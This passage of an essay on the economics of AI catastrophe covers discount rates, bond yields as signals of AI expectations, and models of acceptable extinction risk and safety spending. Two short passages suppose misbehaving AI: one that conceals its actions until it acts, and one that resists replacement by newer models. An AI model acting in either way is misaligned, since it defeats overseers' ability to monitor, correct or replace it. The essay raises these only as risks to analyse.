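They argue that investors who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so borrowers must offer a higher real yield to attract money. The yield must also rise if investors expect AI to kill everyone, because saving would then be pointless. In the Ramsey formula, the first expectation raises g and the second raises δ. With δ = 1%, η = 1 and growth of 1%, the real yield is 2%. Growth of 30% would make it 31%.

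In a 2023 forum post, three economists concluded from low real yields on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong about it.

The effect is much smaller, though, when investors think doom is possible but unlikely. If there is a probability P that nobody will be alive to collect on a bond that matures in T years, its yield has to rise by −ln(1 − P)/T to make up for it:

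| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 percentage points | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

The same figures are upper limits for a chance of a boom, since even unlimited wealth could at most make the bond's payment worthless. A low yield is therefore good evidence that investors don't think either outcome is close to certain. It is weak evidence about whether they would put the chance at 2% or 10%, the range that matters for most decisions about safety.

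Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, they found that expected growth and real rates move together. They also used surprises in the value of new patents to argue that growth expectations cause the higher rates. This is decent evidence that the link between growth and yields holds for ordinary growth. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, the overlapping periods aren't independent, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, and none of these countries has come anywhere near 30% growth.

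The paper also lists ways the growth branch could fail. AI might make the future more uncertain, and people who fear a bad outcome save more. People might care mainly about having more than their neighbours, in which case a boom that enriches everyone would leave them as keen to save as before. Or new products might keep money valuable no matter how rich people become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the related objection that economic growth can take different forms. A tenfold rise in the output of today's goods would make an extra dollar much less useful, but a new drug that adds ten years of life would give people an excellent reason to save for it. The points about neighbours and new products don't affect the doom branch, because nobody can spend money after extinction.

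### Yields fell when AI improved

Bond yields have tended to fall on news of faster AI progress, although under the simple theory alone they should rise. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

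To separate good news from bad, they used Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The median forecast of when general AI would arrive moved earlier near 17 of the dates and later near the other 13. Yields fell mainly near the dates when the forecast moved earlier.

A standard model with η = 2 implies that the average release led investors to cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. I find it hard to believe that either is the full explanation.

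If the effects added up, 30 releases would have cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 3 percentage points, so that probability must have been at least that high in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations, that AI might shift wealth towards people who save a lot, or might raise future tax revenue and make government debt safer.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found the same pattern with a narrower test. They estimated the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, and added up its changes in the three days around each AI release. Across those windows the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, although it rose by about one point over the whole period. News about government deficits explained around a fifth of that rise, and they call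 the rest a puzzle.

Policymakers also disagree about whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who expects AI to raise the long-run rate by increasing investment and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

### Where yields stand in late 2026

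Real yields are no longer low. The US 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). In August, the 30-year real yield was around 3%, close to its highest in 18 years (Reuters, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the rise in 10-year yields between February and September was in real yields, not expected inflation.

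This is the direction that Chow and colleagues predicted, but there are several competing explanations:

- **Borrowing by AI companies.** Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, Reuters reported, twice as much as in all of 2025. This would raise yields even if investors expected no boom and no catastrophe.
- **Government deficits.** Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, points out that long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, and blames public debt.
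- **Confidence in growth.** Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, thinks traders increasingly believe that the weak growth of recent decades is over.
- **A return to normal.** In the Hoover Institution's *What Surging Interest Rates Are Telling Us*, the economist John Cochrane includes the possibility that real rates are going back to their historical level after two unusual decades.

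Brooks's test covers a single week, and Klein's explanation overlaps with the AI explanation, since AI is a leading reason to expect faster growth. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to extract a forecast about AI. The level of real yields is more informative than their rise. With δ = 1% and η = 1, a real yield of 2.9% is consistent with growth of about 1.9% and no extinction risk. Investors as a group clearly aren't counting on 30% growth within ten years.

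Yields also move too quickly to be a reliable basis for long-term valuation. The 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Discounted at that yield, a benefit a century away would have lost a quarter of its present value in those ten days.

### Counting the same danger twice

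If expecting an AI catastrophe raises interest rates, then market rates partly reflect the risk of that catastrophe. Using them to value its prevention gives a perverse result, because the more likely investors think the catastrophe is, the less preventing it appears to be worth.

Suppose the real yield is 2%, then rises to 4% because investors come to believe that AI brings a 2% chance of extinction every year. An analyst is valuing a measure that would prevent a permanent loss of goods starting in twenty years. The present value of that loss is 34 times its yearly size at a 2% discount rate, but only 11 times at 4%. The measure's estimated value therefore falls by two-thirds because investors have become more afraid of AI. If the analyst uses the 4% rate and also multiplies by the chance that humanity survives to enjoy the goods, they count the extinction risk twice.

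Subtracting the effect of this fear from the yield would solve the problem, but nobody knows how much to subtract. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), shows that in a standard model "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (an end to scarcity) have identical effects on asset prices, because money is useless in both. The later version offers a partial test. Two bonds that mature on the same date both become worthless after doom or bliss, so the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect if neither happens. The ratio between ordinary and inflation-linked bonds shifted around the time of AI releases, so changing fears of doom or hopes of bliss can't be the only reason yields fell. But no such ratio can be used to distinguish fear of doom from hope of bliss.

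For climate policy, the risk of extinction probably had little effect on market interest rates, because few investors in 2007 expected warming to wipe out humanity before their bonds matured. For AI, it is safer to choose δ by argument, rather than infer it from market rates, and to account for the chance of extinction separately.

### Less time to find out

A danger that develops slowly leaves time to change policy. Weitzman noted that at 2007 emission rates, greenhouse gases would take about half a century to reach 550 parts per million, and that warming above 6 °C was much more likely in two centuries than in one. The same inertia makes warming hard to stop, because temperatures keep rising long after emissions fall. Still, governments have had decades of measurements to learn from.

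An AI catastrophe might give far less warning than climate change. Software spreads faster than the atmosphere warms, and a system that conceals what it is doing could leave no clear signal until it acts. Other AI dangers, such as people handing over one decision after another to AI, would build up gradually and leave more room for correction.

Postponing a payment for ten years saves 13% of its cost at a discount rate of 1.4% and 45% at 6%. If a safety measure is worth ten times its cost, waiting is worthwhile only if it forfeits less than 1.3% of the benefit at the lower rate, or 4.5% at the higher one. Waiting could save more if the measure turned out to be unnecessary, but never more than the whole cost, so it can't justify giving up more than a tenth of the benefit. Someone who thinks that a tenth of the danger falls within the next decade should therefore pay now at either rate, unless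 the measure would work much better later.

The calculation changes when people postpone the technology itself. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying adoption of a technology with large benefits and large harms can be best if the harms are partly irreversible. Chow and colleagues describe the result as a case for gradual adoption. In climate policy, waiting for evidence usually meant emitting more in the meantime. With AI, a slower release delays the benefits but gives researchers time to study one generation of systems before companies build the next. That time is useful only if the earlier systems fail in ways that people can notice and survive.

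## What do economic estimates of AI catastrophe assume about the future?

Economists have used models to estimate how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for AI's possible benefits, and how much is worth spending to reduce that risk. Their estimates of the acceptable risk range from less than 0.001% to more than 90%. Most of these estimates depend on δ, but they differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much a year of life is worth and whose years count.

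### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In the simpler of two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones assumes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. People should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction then equals the gain from 10% more consumption. This ratio is about six in the United States today. How long people should keep using AI therefore depends on η, which determines how fast the ratio rises as they get richer.

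With η = 1, Americans should continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point falls to a ratio of five. Americans have already passed that ratio, so they should never start. Jones describes both yearly risks as "completely made up".

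His second model treats the danger as a single gamble when people adopt the technology. If they survive, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. In a more extreme version it becomes infinite at once. These are the largest risks of extinction worth taking:

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

When η = 2, wellbeing cannot exceed 7, so even infinite wealth raises it only from 6 to 7 and justifies only a slightly larger gamble than 10% growth does.

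Jones discounts total wellbeing at 2% a year in this model. Putting in δ from the climate dispute instead, with a constant population and 10% growth, changes the limits a good deal:

| η | Nordhaus's δ (1.5%) | Stern's δ (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.15% |

A lower δ makes the planner bolder when η is 1 and more cautious when η is 2 or 3. With η = 1, faster growth keeps adding to wellbeing forever, and a patient planner sees an enormous gain. With η = 2, ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling within a couple of centuries anyway. AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction would take away everything that comes after. (δ made no difference to Ord's threshold because his technology multiplied wellbeing by the same amount in every future year.)

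The same reversal appears in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), which compares 1.75% growth without transformative AI to growth of up to 40% with it. At 30% growth and η = 1, lowering δ from 5% to 0.2% raises the risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept from 34% to 88%. At η = 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%.

Growiec and Prettner consider η = 1.5 realistic, and with δ = 3% they also get a limit of 0.28%. They conclude that a benevolent planner would refuse AI unless it were almost completely safe. At η = 2 their limit is about 0.001%, thousands of times stricter than Jones's.

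Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. Jones chooses this level so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, to match the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner set it at subsistence, and their results are consistent with people today consuming about 47,000 times the subsistence level. For an average American, that would put subsistence at roughly a dollar a year. Someone who thinks life is still worth living on that amount would gain almost nothing from getting richer and would lose a great deal by dying. With η = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption.

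If their model used Jones's six years instead, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. Varying δ between 0.2% and 5% changes the acceptable risk much less. Their strictest results therefore depend on an unusually high value of life, which they didn't check against what people pay for safety.

They also consider a case in which extinction is certain but delayed. With the same η, δ and growth, AI would be worth building only if humanity lasted at least 196 years afterwards. Here δ matters a great deal, because at 0.2% this minimum rises to more than 3,500 years. If the danger keeps growing along with consumption, they find AI is never worth building.

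### What if AI also makes people live longer?

Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life don't in the same way. Jones supposes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The largest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% with η = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with η = 3.

The result depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays fixed, so the population grows faster forever when fewer people die. If people instead had fewer children and the population stayed constant, the same number would be alive in every future year with or without the medical advances. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would then see no gain from the longer lives, and the limit would go back to 4.9%.

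Population growth also explains Jones's most surprising result. When he lowers the discount rate until future wellbeing barely loses weight, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in the case with infinite consumption and longer lives. A lower rate would normally make extinction look worse, but here a slightly faster-growing population eventually outweighs almost any chance of losing everyone. In a second example without endless growth, the number of births each year stays fixed, so doubling the lifespan doubles the population, and the highest acceptable risk is 50%.

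*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) counts only people now alive, so it can ignore births. It compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. The paper assumes that, with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises the average remaining lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

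That 97% gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as one today. With a positive δ, the limit is

1 − (δ + 1/1400) ÷ (δ + 1/40)

which is 93% at Stern's δ and 61% at Nordhaus's. So Stern's δ can support a limit of 0.5% or of 93%. In the first case the planner cares about every later generation and expects AI to bring mainly wealth. In the second, only people now alive count, and they expect AI to let them live for centuries.

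The limit is only as reliable as the 1,400-year figure, which is an assumption about what medicine could achieve. Bostrom also recognises that the choice between now and never is too narrow, because people could wait while researchers make the technology safer. In his basic model, if the risk is 20% today, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about two percentage points, because a smaller improvement wouldn't make up for the people who die of other causes in the meantime. Most of the delays he calculates are under ten years, and discounting lengthens them because it reduces the value of the centuries to be gained. His preferred strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

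A forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that the analysis leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk, and that including it could change the best date for superintelligence. For someone who counts later generations, the people who would die during a delay are a small part of what is at stake.

### What would people now alive pay for safety?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that people will build AI in any case and models how much of their income they choose to spend on making it safer. Deciding how much to spend doesn't require a forecast of how good life with AI would be.

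He starts with the value that US agencies use when they regulate things like road safety, about $10 million for a statistical life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This can exceed a year's income (GDP per person is about $85,000) because the $10 million covers all the years a person has left. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

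Jones offers the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison. The disease killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back their economic activity. This shows that a rich country will give up a lot to avoid a risk of that size, but Jones doubts that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to be completely rid of the risk. To find out how much they should spend when spending is only partly effective, Jones uses a model with these baseline assumptions:

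- AI brings a single 1% chance of extinction, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what is left.
- δ is about 1% and η is 2.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Jones's slides put the effectiveness assumption more simply: a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

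Jones estimates in the baseline case that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. Jones then varies the uncertain inputs in 10 million simulations, with the starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best share averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Giving some weight to one future generation the same size as the present one raises the baseline estimate to 29.5%.

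These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life they are based on. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP costs $85,000 a person for a reduction worth $25,000. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the spending in decades, which would make safety spending look ten times as cost-effective as it is.

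When both are in the same units, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. Because the benefit is proportional to the starting risk, the paper's 15.8% would be correct if that risk were 10% instead of 1%. A 5% risk, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would justify spending 8.3% a year. In a rough recalculation, the best amount is above zero in about 15% of the simulations, compared with 67% in the paper. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the share rises to about half.

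So Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety is usually worthwhile holds only if the risk is higher than he assumed or the spending is more effective. His more basic point still stands. People's concern for their own lives can justify a large safety budget, even if future generations are given no weight.

The dispute about δ hardly affects this estimate. The $10 million already reflects how much people discount their own later years, so δ matters only for the ten-year wait. Replacing Jones's 1% with Stern's or Nordhaus's δ would change the value of safety by less than 10%.

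In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to people now alive, already calls for much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Their case rests mainly on those people's self-interest, not on *longtermism*, the view that improving the very long-term future is an especially important moral aim. They object that one common longtermist argument would require the present generation to reduce existential risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices, and that a democratic government can't base its policy on such a requirement.

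Valuing a programme by what citizens would pay for their own protection answers Nordhaus's complaint about planners who impose their own values on everyone else. It requires no assumptions about the distant future. If a US programme cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save an average of 34,000 lives in a population of about 340 million. At $10 million each, those lives would be worth $340 billion, compared with about $290 billion for 1% of US GDP.

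Finding a programme that achieves this is the hard part. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly but points out that Jones never says who would pay. National governments are the natural candidates, but each would prefer that the others paid, since one country's safety research protects everyone.

### How far would spending lower the risk?

The economist Joshua Gans doubts that the money could buy much safety. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that people won't do this because AI is worth too much to them.

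If Gans is right, making AI safer means slowing it down, and people would lose the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. Those benefits could be worth much more than any research budget. But slowing down may not be the only option. Governments could also pay for security at AI companies, tests before release, and research into controlling systems that nobody fully trusts. Nobody has shown how well these measures work, so their effect is uncertain, but that doesn't justify assuming it is zero.

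His second argument is that a superintelligence might kill people if it expected them to threaten its existence, but people have no reason to threaten something so valuable to them. So he thinks it would become dangerous only once it had stopped being useful. The weakness is that AI as a whole can be valuable while particular systems are not. Companies routinely replace old models, and a system that tried to avoid replacement would conflict with them however much they valued its successor. It might also compete with people for resources.

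*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the related criticism that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to help them. If those incentives are strong, the starting risk is lower, so any programme has less risk to remove.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives much more optimistic figures. It models how one AI company divides its computing power. At first, half goes to making AI more capable, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety research. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage, so doing it early protects more of the period.

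In the main scenario, the company moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, and customers lose about two months' worth of services. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a version with lower initial risk. Gan presents these figures as results of a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk. They estimate what safety research would achieve if it worked as the model assumes.

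These assumptions differ widely. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year of GDP removes a quarter of the risk, whereas in Gan's scenarios two months of one company's services remove between a third and nearly a half. Neither figure comes from measuring what past safety work achieved. A programme could even increase the danger. Gan notes that safety research sometimes also makes AI more capable, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

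Gan's method does have one advantage, which is that it avoids having to value future generations. It does this by having the regulator in the model look for the lowest probability of catastrophe achievable for a fixed loss of services. Someone still has to decide how large a loss customers should accept.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much a planner would pay for safety, but largely leave out how effectively spending reduces risk. With η = 1, δ = 3% and 30% growth, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, the sacrifice would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. No one knows how to remove the whole risk, however. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and call the underinvestment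 "colossal". They are probably right that $50 million was too little, but willingness to pay for perfect safety can't show how much more would have been useful.

The first few billion dollars may well achieve more per dollar than the next few hundred billion, because they can pay for the best researchers and the most obvious precautions. A $1 billion US programme costs about $3 per person, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. Someone who doubts that 1% of GDP could be spent well can still support a $1 billion programme.

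### A break-even sum

Economists can use the value of a statistical life to calculate how effective a larger programme has to be. Suppose the United States spends 1% of one year's GDP on safety.

1. With GDP per person at $85,000, the programme costs each person $850.
2. At $10 million a life, cutting everyone's risk of death by q is worth q × $10 million to each person.
3. The two are equal when q is 850 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0085%. Counting only people now alive, the break-even probability is therefore about 1 in 12,000.
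4. To include later generations, assume that population and wellbeing stay constant and that people now alive have 40 years left. The whole future is then worth 1/δ years of present wellbeing, and the next 40 years are worth (1 − e^(−40δ))/δ. Dividing the first by the second shows how much larger the loss becomes:

**1 ÷ (1 − e^(−40δ))**

This is about 2.2 at Nordhaus's δ and 25 at Stern's. The break-even probability becomes roughly 1 in 26,000 for Nordhaus and 1 in 300,000 for Stern, so their disagreement about δ moves it about elevenfold. (At δ = 1% the multiplier is almost exactly 3. This is also how much Jones's single future generation adds to the value of survival, so his "modest altruism" is equivalent to counting every later generation at his own discount rate.)

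These figures illustrate the argument that Shulman and Thornley reject. Taken literally, Stern's δ would justify giving up a year's GDP to lower the risk by 1 in 3,000. Few voters would agree to that, and the calculation isn't reliable for so large a sacrifice anyway, because each additional dollar people give up matters more to them than the last.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation assumes that the catastrophe is immediate extinction and that humanity faces no later dangers beyond those δ allows for. It counts only Americans and assumes that wellbeing never improves. The assumption about wellbeing matters little if η is 2, because wellbeing could then rise by at most a sixth, but it would matter much more if η were 1. The calculation also treats a 1% risk that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 1% of people. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both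 cases, but Jones notes that many people think the risk to everyone is worse.

The table changes the most important assumptions one at a time and shows the smallest cut in risk that breaks even:

| Assumption | Living people only | All generations, δ = 1.5% | All generations, δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| The catastrophe would come in 20 years | about 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 294,000 |
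| A life is worth $750,000 | 1 in 880 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 22,500 |
| The US pays, but everyone in the world counts | 1 in 280,000 | 1 in 630,000 | 1 in 7 million |

Gans reports that Judith Chevalier inferred the $750,000 figure from how much society spends on protection against asteroids. Using it makes the break-even cut about 13 times larger, a slightly bigger effect than that of the whole dispute about δ. But asteroid spending is weak evidence of what a life is worth. Governments may spend little because they haven't thought much about asteroids, or because more money wouldn't buy much more protection. The $10 million figure comes from choices about more familiar risks.

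Counting everyone now alive, at the same $10 million each, makes the break-even cut 24 times smaller. An American government that cared equally about foreigners but ignored future people would have almost the same break-even cut as one that cared only about Americans but used Stern's δ.

Later dangers make the disagreement about δ matter less. A planner who discounts the future only because of a 20% chance of extinction every century, equivalent to a δ of 0.22%, has a threshold of about 1 in 138,000. Adding the same danger to Nordhaus's 1.5% gives a threshold of 1 in 24,000, which is less than six times as high.

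### When would δ decide the answer?

Estimates of the risk vary by more than this elevenfold difference. The AI researchers' 5% is 13 times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and the individual opinions that Growiec and Prettner collect range from below 0.01% to above 95%.

The break-even cut is the same whatever the original risk, but 1 in 12,000 is almost the whole of a 0.01% risk and a tiny part of a 50% risk. The table shows what share of the original risk a programme costing 1% of one year's GDP must remove to break even:

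| Original risk | Living people only | All generations, δ = 1.5% | All generations, δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 85% | 38% | 3.3% |
| 0.38% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.85% | 0.38% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.17% | 0.08% | 0.007% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.008% | 0.0007% |

In Jones's baseline, spending 1% of one year's GDP would remove about 0.35% of the risk. At that effectiveness, the benefits to living people alone justify the spending if the original risk is at least 2.5%. If later generations also count, the threshold falls to 1.1% with Nordhaus's δ and 0.1% with Stern's.

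Stern and Nordhaus would therefore both fund the programme at the AI researchers' risk estimate of 5%, and both reject it at 0.01%. They would disagree if the risk were between 0.1% and 1.1%, which includes the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. If the spending were ten times as effective, they would disagree only between 0.01% and 0.11%, so both would fund the programme at the superforecasters' estimate.
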